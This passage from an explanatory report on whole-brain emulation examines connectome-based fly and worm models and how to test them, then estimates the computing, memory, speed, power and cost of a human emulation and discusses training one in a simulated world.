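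Accounts differ on how Eon joined the parts. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. In its own post, Eon mentions this as one way to connect a brain to a body but says it set the connections by hand. Eon had not released enough detail for outsiders to check.

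The video therefore adds little to the evidence for the brain model. Shiu and colleagues had already shown in a model without a body that sugar activates MN9 and that touching the antennae activates the grooming neurons. The realistic walking comes from the body's walking programs. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that with a body like this, even random signals could look like fly behaviour, because the programs would turn them into tidy steps. The foundation, which advocates careful testing of brain emulations, also says the virtual world may be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or "embodied model".

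### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx* (2026), about a deliberately absurd model. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly and got the fly to walk.

The strength of each worm connection depended on the number of synapses and never changed. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body reached the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, which also stayed fixed. The only trained part was the last stage, an artificial neural network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted this network until the legs moved like those of a real walking fly.

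The result looked very realistic, although worms have no legs. The trained network could use any signal that changed in step with the legs and was complex enough to convert into leg movements, so the signal did not have to come from a fly's brain. Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that the brain model resembles a real brain.

The sphinx's method differs from Eon's. Eon says its brain model triggers walking programs through neurons that do similar jobs in real flies, whereas Brunton's team trained a network to interpret signals from the wrong animal. But either could walk convincingly with a bad brain model, so a viewer can't judge the brain model from the walking.

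*eLife* published three reviews with the preprint. The reviewers agreed with the warning but thought the case for it was incomplete. Brunton's team claimed that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they had not tried one. One reviewer asked them to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of the same wiring or some other simple system. Without that test, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring helped.

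The worm's wiring may have helped. Two reviewers pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically and that flies probably walk using simple rhythm-generating circuits. Training the network might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's nervous system to six legs. If so, the same approach might not work for less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

The reviewers also thought the warning should apply beyond reinforcement learning. Any model with many adjustable numbers can fit a short stretch of behaviour, and that behaviour may be easy to copy anyway. One reviewer asked how the team would have known the model was meaningless if they had not built it to be. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, would the results have shown whether the brain model was right?

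A wave of videos followed the release of the male fly's map, which includes the nerve cord. In them, a fly connectome seems to play *Beat Saber*, run *Doom*, act in *Minecraft* or control a robot. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines how these demonstrations were made and finds that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said that it was overtrained on one track, did not work on others and made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome itself, so the original wiring hardly mattered. Mineault still thinks that including the nerve cord could greatly improve simulations, because it lets modellers connect the brain to a virtual body through the fly's own motor circuits.

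### How to test a brain model

A useful test is one that a bad model would probably fail. Modellers could hold back some recordings of brain activity while building a model and then check whether it predicts them. This is harder than matching recordings used to tune the model, as BAAIWorm does, but it is not enough by itself, because a model can do it without any information about the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and colleagues, who trained ordinary neural networks only on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict unseen activity for up to about 20 seconds. A connectome-based model should at least do better than that.

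Incomplete recordings of brain activity are another obstacle. The best recordings so far that capture neurons at once and with single-cell detail cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

Interfering with the brain is a stricter test. A model that has only learned which neurons tend to be active together may fail when one of them is silenced, while a model that captures how neurons affect each other should still predict what happens. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of test for feeding and grooming. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) applies it to a small set of worm neurons that help control movement. The modellers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the responses with those that Randi and colleagues had measured in real worms. A full emulation would have to pass such tests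 across the whole brain, including when several neurons are changed at once.

The model should also do things that nobody trained or tuned it to do. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain works as a compass, with an active spot that moves around the ring as the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass. Finding it would be more convincing than watching the fly reach food, because a simple program could steer towards food without a compass. Shiu and colleagues mention an earlier model of this circuit, built from similar neurons, that reproduced the moving spot, but nobody has shown that Eon's fly does.

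Finally, modellers can scramble the wiring and see whether the model still works. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test is a good example, although refitting their constant for each shuffled network would have made it stricter. If a model includes training, the scrambled version needs the same training, because training may compensate for the wrong wiring. If the scrambled fly learns to walk as well as the original, the connectome contributed nothing important to the walking. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the sphinx project, told The Transmitter that the project points to this kind of control for anyone who combines connectomes with deep learning.

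### Would the same approach work in a mammal?

Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that wiring accounts for much of what they do. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on learning. Because fly brains are so alike, Shiu and colleagues could find the same cell types in the map of one fly and in the living flies they tested. If human neurons have no such counterparts in other people's brains, as Sandberg and Bostrom expect, it would be much harder to check a model of one person's brain against other people's.

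The fly's visual system is also unusually easy to model. Its repeating structure let the team reduce more than a million unknown connection strengths to a few hundred, and they already knew what task the circuit performs. Nobody could specify a comparable task for most of the human cortex. Treating each neuron as a single point was reasonable partly because many neurons in this part of the fly are small. In a mammal's larger neurons, different branches may do different things at the same time, which would require models that divide each neuron into several compartments.

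None of these models learns from experience, which is a more serious gap for the route to superintelligence. Training may change their connections, but not through the biological rules by which a fly or a worm learns. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that the way connections change with experience is "what makes a brain a brain". A fly does not have to learn to extend its proboscis for sugar, so a model with fixed connections can get this right, but that is no evidence that a human emulation with the right wiring could learn a new job.

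Vertebrate models are still at an early stage. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on partial wiring maps of young zebrafish can predict activity in a circuit that controls eye movements. In mice, they describe only early attempts at detailed models of pieces of cortex. The MICrONS project's mouse sample includes wiring and activity from the same cells, so it could be used to test whether a wiring map predicts activity in a brain shaped by learning. But the sample is only a cubic millimetre, so a modeller would have to guess most of the signals arriving from the rest of the brain.

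## How much computing would a human emulation need, and how fast could it run?

To run an emulation, a computer has to hold the whole brain model in memory and update it fast enough to keep up with the brain. Nobody can give a firm figure for either requirement, because nobody knows how much biological detail the model needs. For any given level of detail, though, simple multiplication gives a rough figure. If fairly simple models of neurons and synapses are enough, the largest computers of 2026 might run a human emulation at around natural speed. Running it thousands or millions of times faster would probably take a different kind of hardware.

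### Counting the operations

Computer scientists measure computing work in floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total for a human emulation depends on the number of synapses, how often the computer updates them and how many operations each update takes.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the total for a moderately detailed model. Each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse becomes briefly stronger or weaker depending on how recently it was active. The computer advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, because a spike lasts only about a millisecond. Updating one synapse takes about 8 operations, so the synapses need

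1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 steps a second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Simulating a neuron takes about 345 operations per step, more than a synapse needs, but there are roughly 2,000 synapses for every neuron. Together, the 86 billion neurons need about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2% of the total.

This model has no long-term plasticity, so it would be a frozen-weight emulation. Adding learning rules would require more computing, but many of them describe changes that take minutes or hours, so the computer could apply those once a second instead of 10,000 times.

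Sandberg and Bostrom made similar estimates in 2008 for most of the levels of detail described earlier. The table compares them with El Capitan, an American supercomputer that can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

| Model | Operations a second | Compared with El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁵ | less than a thousandth |
| Spiking network (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ | about half |
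| Five-compartment neurons (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8 times |
| Electrophysiology (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | about 6,000 times |
| Metabolome (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | about 6 million times |
| Proteins, their states and positions (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ | 60 million times or more |
| Single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10⁴³ | about 6 × 10²⁴ times |

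The figure of 10¹⁸ for the spiking network seems to be an arithmetic error. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ synapses, 1,000 steps a second and 10 operations per step, which gives 10¹⁹. The corrected figure is close to the one from Zanichelli and colleagues, but this is partly a coincidence. The 2008 estimate has more synapses, which raises the total, and longer steps, which lower it.

The jump to 10²² comes from simulating the neurons' branches. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments, about one for every synapse, whereas five compartments per neuron would total only 4.3 × 10¹¹. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron are thought to be enough in many situations, but that a highly detailed model could need hundreds. The number of compartments needed per neuron could therefore change the computing requirement a thousandfold.

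No foreseeable computer could emulate a brain at the levels below that. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover a few microseconds at most, even on powerful hardware, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. If the brain has no scale separation above the level of molecules, faster computers will not make emulation feasible.

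Sandberg and Bostrom also predicted that a $1 billion project could buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by about 2008 if supercomputers kept improving at their recent rate, or by 2023 at the slower rate of ordinary computers. The slower forecast was about right, because El Capitan passed that mark in 2024 and machines of its class typically cost around $600 million. Under the slower forecast, $1 billion would buy the 10²² operations a second needed to emulate electrophysiology by about 2049.

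Simulating a body and its surroundings would add little to the computing needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a body with some 600 muscles would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a convincing world several times that. Fitting the model to data before it runs could take a lot of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues say they cannot reliably estimate how much.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a much lower figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. Such software could use any method that worked, while an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own method, including its inefficiencies. An emulation running at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would need 14,000 times as much computing as Carlsmith's figure.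 To get down to his figure, its builders would have to understand what the brain's circuits compute well enough to rewrite them, and emulation is supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

### Skipping the idle synapses

Most of the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations accomplish nothing. Neurons in recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus often average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps no spike arrives at a given synapse. An event-driven program ignores the synapse until a spike does arrive, then uses a formula to work out how the synapse has changed in the meantime. This takes about 100 operations. With one spike a second, the synapses need

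1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 operations = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second,

or about 800 times fewer than before. The neurons still have to be updated at every step, because the equations for their ion channels are hard to skip through. That leaves a total of about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, a 44-fold saving. Four spikes a second would raise the total only to about 3.7 × 10¹⁷.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a larger saving, of several orders of magnitude. But their own figure for the neurons limits the overall saving to about 47-fold, even if the synapses required no computation. They also warn that the saving shrinks in large, densely connected, highly active networks, because the computer spends more time keeping track of spikes. If an event-driven program did work at human scale, the arithmetic would be within El Capitan's capacity.

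### Holding and moving the data

Memory use is harder to reduce, because the computer has to store every synapse, even the idle ones. The earlier estimate used nine bytes per synapse, which came to about 1.5 petabytes. The more detailed synapses need about 16 bytes each, or 2.7 petabytes in total, and long-term plasticity could double that, because the computer would also have to store a record of each synapse's recent activity. A reasonable range for an emulation that can learn is 3 to 5 petabytes.

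El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so one such emulation could nearly fill it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes, so holding 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 of them, though newer chips have more memory.

The computer also has to move data between memory and the processors. If it read all 16 bytes of every synapse at every step, it would move 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, so the computer would need 9 million chips, even though about 210,000 could do the arithmetic. An event-driven program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, which cuts the traffic to around 10¹⁶ bytes a second. A few thousand chips could handle that in theory, or tens of thousands if scattered reads slowed them down. The main limit would then be memory capacity.

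This imbalance has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

The advertised speeds of AI computers can overstate how fast they would run a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like xAI's Colossus could run a human emulation. Its original 100,000 H100s could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, but that figure includes special circuits for multiplying the large, dense blocks of numbers used in AI models. Brain connections are sparse and scattered, so an emulation could make little use of these circuits. Without them, the cluster's peak is about 1.3 ×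 10¹⁹ operations a second at the same precision, which is slightly less than a step-by-step emulation would need, though an event-driven one would have a better chance.

### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, although none was a copy of one. In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Lu, Zeng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) described a run with 10 billion neurons on 2,000 GPUs and estimated that a whole brain would need tens of thousands of them.

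The simulation ran more slowly when neurons fired more often. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), a companion paper, calls the computing time per second of brain time the real-time factor, so a real-time factor of 65 is a speed-up factor of 1/65. The slowest result, a speed-up factor of about 1/120, comes from a network much more active than the human cortex typically is.

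The Fudan model left out a lot to reach this size:

- **Wiring.** With no human connectome to copy, the team used brain scans to estimate how likely neurons in one 3-millimetre cube were to connect to those in another, then drew the individual connections at random.
- **Number of synapses.** Neurons in the cortex had 1,000 inputs on average and those in the cerebellum and brainstem 100. The total was less than a third of 170 trillion.
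- **Neuron shape.** Every cell was a point neuron.
- **Time steps.** Each step lasted a full millisecond. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would mean ten times as many updates.
- **Individual synaptic strengths.** The team adjusted a smaller network of 200 million neurons until its simulated blood-flow signals resembled a person's functional MRI scans. They then drew the strengths for the large network from the distributions they had found.

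The result could not contain anyone's memories, but it did show what limited the hardware's speed. According to Lu and colleagues, communication and memory access were bigger limits than arithmetic. The most intensive part of the calculation used less than 2% of each GPU's theoretical peak. In a smaller test, an artificial network in which each cube connected only to two neighbours ran much faster than one with brain-like wiring, although both had the same number of neurons and synapses per neuron. Part of the slowness therefore comes from the brain's long-range wiring.

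*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) went further, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the smaller computers, or nodes, that make up LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' peak. One reason the share was so low is that brain simulations send huge numbers of tiny messages. The average message was 357 bytes, but the network works best with packets of several thousand, so Feng and colleagues bundled messages travelling in the same direction.

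They also saved memory by not storing all the synapses. Their program can regenerate the same connections for a neuron from a fixed rule each time it needs them. This is efficient for a network whose wiring came from a rule, but it would not work for an emulation of a real brain, because a lifetime of learning has shaped the connections and no short rule can reproduce them. The computer would also have to store any changes to synapses while the program runs. A run with 100 trillion generated synapses is therefore weaker evidence about an emulation's memory needs than its size suggests.

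A third project modelled fewer neurons in much more detail. In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). According to the Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model tracks ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each branching neuron, with the cortex in a resting state. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project and co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, called it a "technical milestone" in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Brain simulation*.

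Feng and colleagues report that the Fugaku run used 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. The Fudan run had nearly 25 million per node. The machines differ, and the Fugaku team may have put fewer neurons on each node for speed, but the Fugaku simulation's extra detail probably explains most of the gap. At 62 neurons per node, a human brain would need about 1.4 billion nodes. The mouse simulation also leaves out most of the mouse's brain, and its wiring cannot be that of a real animal because no complete map of a mouse cortex is available.

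The table adds some earlier runs. The figures come from Lu and colleagues and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,481 |
| Network with distance-based wiring, K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 416 or 578 (sources differ) |
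| Human-scale brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Cat-scale cerebellum, Shoubu | 1 billion | not listed | 0.78 |
| Small cerebellum, four GPUs | 1.05 million | not listed | 0.88 |

The last two ran slightly faster than real time. They used 1-millisecond time steps, and the cerebellum is unusually easy to divide among processors because the same small circuit repeats throughout it. No human-scale run in the table comes close to real time.

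### Why might an emulation be faster than a brain?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that digital minds could be much faster than biological ones. He compares the speeds of their components. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor completes billions of cycles. Light in a vacuum travels 2.5 million times faster than signals in the fastest axons, which move at about 120 metres a second.

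His two main examples are speed-ups of ten thousand and a million. At ten thousand times natural speed, an emulation would experience more than a year of thought in an hour. At a million, it would experience a thousand years in less than nine hours.

The brain has separate physical machinery for every synapse, and all of it works at the same time. A computer has far fewer processors, so each has to work through a long list of neurons and synapses before simulated time can advance. If each processor were a million times faster than a neuron but had to do the work of a million neurons, the emulation would run no faster than the brain. With 40,000 chips, each would be responsible for about 2 million neurons and 4 billion synapses.

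The chips also have to wait for one another. A neuron's next state may depend on spikes from neurons on other chips, so no chip can run far ahead. This makes it hard to speed up the emulation by adding chips, because each chip then has less to compute but still has to exchange messages with the rest.

### How fast could today's chips go?

A 0.1-millisecond step lasts 100 microseconds in real time. If an emulation runs at *N* times natural speed, the computer has

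100 / *N* microseconds

to finish all the calculations and communication for that step. At five times natural speed it has 20 microseconds, and at a hundred times it has one.

If the emulation ran on 20,000 H100 chips, each would hold 4.3 million five-compartment neurons and perform about 1.5 billion operations per step. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed without its matrix circuits, those operations would take about 11 microseconds. The arithmetic alone would therefore limit the emulation to about nine times natural speed. If communication added 9 microseconds per step, the limit would fall to about five times natural speed.

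That limit depends on the choice of 20,000 chips, which is too few. Together they hold only 1.6 petabytes, while an emulation that can learn needs 3 to 5. The builders could make it fit by deleting the weakest half or two-thirds of the synapses, but nobody has shown that an emulated brain would still work properly afterwards. Some later learning may also take place in weak synapses.

A larger set of chips would solve the memory problem and leave each chip fewer neurons to simulate. The table shows how this would affect the speed limit, assuming the chips reach their peak speed and each exchange of messages takes 9 microseconds.

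| Chips | Memory | Computing per step | Speed limit, exchange at every step | Speed limit, exchange every ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.6 petabytes | 11.4 microseconds | 5 times | 8 times |
| 40,000 | 3.2 petabytes | 5.7 microseconds | 7 times | 15 times |
| 62,500 | 5 petabytes | 3.7 microseconds | 8 times | 22 times |

Tripling the number of chips does not triple the speed, because communication takes up a larger share of each step. The last column shows how the builders could reduce the time spent on communication. Real spikes take time to travel along axons, so a spike that reaches its target ten steps later does not have to cross the computer's network within one step. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, spikes had an average delay of 76 steps. The program sends urgent spikes first and uses the spare time to send others early. Some delays were only one step, though,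 so exchanging messages every ten steps would work only if neurons with the shortest delays between them shared a chip.

All these speeds are best cases. If 62,500 chips reached only 2% of their peak, a little above what the Fudan and LineShine runs achieved, the emulation would run at about half natural speed. Better software might close much of that gap, since Zanichelli and colleagues note that engineers have put far more effort into spreading AI models across many chips than into spreading brain models. Ten or twenty times natural speed is therefore a plausible ceiling for this kind of hardware, but nobody has demonstrated a human-scale network with realistic wiring running even at natural speed.

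### Would brain-like chips help?

Neuromorphic chips imitate the layout of a brain more closely. They store synapse data next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, which reduces waiting for data and wasted operations. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

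About 75 systems the size of Hala Point would have enough neurons for a human brain, but supplying 170 trillion synapses would take more than 1,300. Most neuromorphic chips also use simple neurons, so they would be of little use if a faithful emulation needed detailed branches and ion channels. If neuroscientists discover a new form of plasticity, engineers can change a program, but they may need a new chip if the learning rule is built into the circuit.

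Some neuromorphic systems are built for speed. In BrainScaleS, a research system from Heidelberg, analogue circuits behave like neurons without a processor calculating each step. Their voltages follow similar equations but change much faster than those of living cells. Because every neuron has its own circuit, adding neurons does not slow the others down, which makes BrainScaleS the closest existing technology to what the speed argument assumes.

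Communication would still limit a large system. At a thousand times natural speed, a signal that takes 1 millisecond to pass between two neurons has to arrive within 1 microsecond. A single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, and a message may need several hops. A human-scale machine at that speed would need faster links, or a design in which nearly all urgent signals travel only short distances. Small accelerated circuits show that model neurons can run fast, but they do not test communication across a large system.

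### Clock speed and the speed of light

The requirements are much stricter at the speeds in Bostrom's examples. The table is based on a processor with 2 billion cycles a second and a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain.

| Speed-up | Time for a 0.1 ms step | Processor cycles in that time | Time for a 10 ms signal | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 200,000 | 10 milliseconds | 3,000 km |
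| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 200 | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 20 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m |

At ten thousand times natural speed, the processor gets 20 cycles per step. That is perhaps enough to update one simple neuron, so the machine would need about one processor or circuit per neuron. At a million times, a step ends before the processor completes one cycle, so no number of digital chips with clocks of a few gigahertz could run this kind of model at that speed. The builders would need longer steps, a much simpler model or circuits that do not work in steps.

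The speed of light then limits the size of the machine. At a millionfold speed-up, a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain would have to arrive in 10 nanoseconds, and light travels only 3 metres in that time. Signals in cables are slower and lose time at every switch, so the whole machine would have to fit in a small room. Signals that take 1 millisecond in the brain would have to stay within 30 centimetres. A data centre with tens of thousands of separate chips is much too large.

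Running an emulation at tens of times natural speed looks possible with improvements to existing hardware, while a million times would require something like a new computing technology. A ten-thousandfold speed-up is less demanding than a millionfold one, since light can cross a large building in the time available for a signal to travel. It doesn't appear to break any physical law, but it would take a machine nobody yet knows how to build, with dedicated circuits for billions of neurons and enough memory beside them for all their synapses.

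### Electricity and running costs

A human brain uses about 20 watts. An H100 GPU can draw up to 700 watts, so 40,000 of them would use up to 28 megawatts, about 1.4 million times as much as the brain, not counting cooling and other equipment.

At the same power, a faster emulation uses less energy per simulated second. At seven times natural speed, the limit in the table for 40,000 chips exchanging messages at every step, each simulated second would take about 4 million joules. If that figure stayed the same at higher speeds, a thousandfold speed-up would draw 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. A millionfold speed-up would draw 4 terawatts, slightly more than the world's average electricity generation. A machine as efficient as the brain could run a million times faster on 20 megawatts, so better hardware could in principle solve the power problem, but the machine would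 be only a few metres across and would still have to shed all that heat.

The cost of renting the chips depends mostly on how much memory the emulation needs. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour, but they have too little memory for an emulation that can learn. The 37,500 to 62,500 chips that could hold one would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. If 40,000 chips could run the emulation at seven times natural speed, an hour of its own time would cost about $11,000, compared with $80,000 at natural speed.

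Those prices should fall as memory gets cheaper. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that the memory a dollar could buy had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, an $80,000 hour would cost about $660 after ten years and between $5 and $6 after twenty. The fall could take considerably longer, because fast memory has improved more slowly than processors and AI developers compete for the same chips.

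## Could an emulation be trained in a simulated world into something smarter than a person?

An emulation would start out, at best, about as capable as the person it copied. To train it into something smarter, its owners would need a simulated world for it to learn in, a model of learning that stays accurate for years, and a way to overcome the limits of the human brain. Engineers could already build a simple version of the world. Nobody has a good enough model of learning, and without one an emulation might retain nothing from even twenty years of training.

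### A body and somewhere to live

Sandberg and Bostrom divide a complete emulation system into several programs. The brain emulator sends motor signals to a body simulator, which turns them into movements and sends back sensations from the muscles, skin and organs. An environment simulator calculates how the surroundings respond and supplies sights and sounds. Supervising software allocates computing power, makes backups and keeps out intruders. A robot in the real world could replace both simulators.

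A brain model could run for a short time without any of this. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 experiment in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. An emulation running at 1,000 times natural speed would experience three days in just over four minutes.

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that even an uploaded person would always need some kind of body. They point out that the brain doesn't cleanly separate controlling the body from thinking. Even frontal areas involved in planning contain maps of the body and its surroundings, and the cerebellum, long known for its role in movement, also contributes to language and emotion. Abstract ideas may also depend on bodily experience. For example, people say that prices "go up", perhaps because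 as children they saw water rise in a cup.

This is good evidence that an emulation must include the parts of the brain that deal with the body. It is weaker evidence that the emulation needs a full body at all times, because people who become paralysed can still reason and learn. Someone who grew up with a body has already had the experiences that Linssen and Lemmens describe, and a scan of that person's brain should preserve what they learned.

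Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two levels of realism for a simulated world. An adequate world gives the emulation enough to see and do for researchers to test it. A convincing world is one the emulation could hardly tell from reality. In 2008 they thought video-game software might already be adequate. A convincing world might matter for the mental health of an emulation that had to live there for years.

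Sight would take the most computing. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 518 to 1,037 trillion operations a second for realistic images at 30 frames a second, though they suspect this is too high because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view. Simulating all the sound in a room measuring two metres on each side could take 16 trillion. They estimate 100 trillion for the body by scaling up a model of 30 arm muscles, which took one processor 240 seconds per frame, to about 600 muscles. Together, these come to well under 1% of the computing needed for the brain model.

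The simulation can also be inexact in places. In one experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, people accepted changes of 20% in an object's length when they were not paying attention to it, and 3% when they were. But eating is hard to simulate because it combines taste, smell and texture, so a convincing meal might need a detailed model of what is in the mouth.

Internal states matter for training as well as comfort. Food is a better reward for a hungry animal than for a full one, and tiredness and stress affect what people remember. Sandberg and Bostrom think fairly simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones could link exercise and eating to the brain. The brain model would have to respond correctly to those signals, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models mostly leave out neuromodulation.

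The spinal cord is worth scanning along with the brain, because some learning takes place there. It has only about 13.5 million neurons, so including it would add almost nothing to the cost of the scan. An emulation given a generic spinal cord instead might need months to learn to move with it.

An emulation would also need company, because people learn language, manners and most of their professional skills from others. Linssen and Lemmens note that much of the communication involved relies on gestures and shared norms. An emulation that chose an unusual body would have trouble communicating with anyone who lacked the same senses. They add that a person given a snake's or a crow's body might be unable to move it properly, because human nervous systems lack the circuits for slithering and flapping.

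### Why must the world run as fast as the brain?

If an emulation runs at *N* times natural speed while its surroundings run at normal speed, everything around it appears to move *N* times too slowly. Gravity seems *N*² times weaker, because the distance an object falls is proportional to the square of the time. At five times natural speed, a dropped cup would seem to fall under 1/25 of normal gravity, and the emulation's reflexes for walking and catching would be wrong.

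A simulated world can avoid this by speeding up along with the brain. It then needs *N* times as many operations a second, which is feasible because it needs so few at normal speed. Timing is harder, because realistic touch may need updates about a thousand times a second, and at a thousandfold speed-up the computer would have about one microsecond for each. A message takes roughly that long to make one hop across a supercomputer's network, so the body model would have to run very close to the parts of the brain model that control it.

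A robot cannot speed up in the same way, because physics limits how fast objects fall and motors turn. Delays also become more noticeable as an emulation runs faster. At five times natural speed, a delay of 50 milliseconds between brain and robot would feel like a quarter of a second. Linssen and Lemmens report that delay is especially harmful to people's sense of being present in a remote body. Robots therefore suit emulations that run at close to natural speed.

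Human teachers have the same limitation. If a teacher took three seconds to answer a question, an emulation running a thousand times faster would experience a 50-minute wait. It could learn from books and recordings, or from other emulations running at the same speed. It could slow down for lessons with people, but then those lessons would take as long as they do now. If a tenth of a 20-year education required live human teachers, that tenth would take two years however fast the computer was.

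### What could it learn there?

A simulated world is best for subjects in which a computer can check the answers or produce realistic practice. An emulation could study mathematics, write and test programs, play games, read or practise movements. Simulated practice can make a learning system better than any human, as it did for programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. But those programs were not copies of brains, and their games had exact rules and clear winners.

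Simulated experiments are much less useful for learning how the real world works. A simulated chemistry laboratory can only produce the results its equations predict. An emulation could find consequences of those equations that nobody had noticed, but if the equations left out an important reaction, it would learn the wrong chemistry. To correct the mistake, someone would have to do a real experiment and report the result. An emulation would have a similar problem learning practical judgement about people, because simulated colleagues would behave only as realistically as their makers could manage.

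### Why is learning the hardest part to copy?

A neuron responds to a signal in milliseconds, but learning involves changes that last for minutes, months or a lifetime. The table shows what happens over each period and how well modellers can reproduce it. The timescales come mainly from Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Timescale | What changes | What modellers have |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Well-tested equations, though nobody knows how much detail each neuron needs |
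| Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with repeated use | Working models with one to three extra variables per synapse |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken more lastingly | Rules fitted to particular laboratory experiments |
| Hours to days | Some synapses form or disappear, and recent memories become more stable | Partial explanations, but no general rules |
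| Weeks to months | Dendrites grow and retract, and a few regions gain new neurons | Little that would work for a whole brain |

Current whole-brain models cover only the first row or two of this table. A human emulation of this kind might behave like a person with severe amnesia, who can hold a conversation but forgets each new fact soon after their attention shifts.

A common rule for the third row is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δ*t* be the time from the arrival of a signal at a synapse to the next spike in the receiving cell. The change in the synapse's strength *w* is then

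Δ*w* = *A* e^(−Δ*t*/*T*) if the signal arrives before the spike, and
Δ*w* = −*B* e^(−|Δ*t*|/*T*) if it arrives after.

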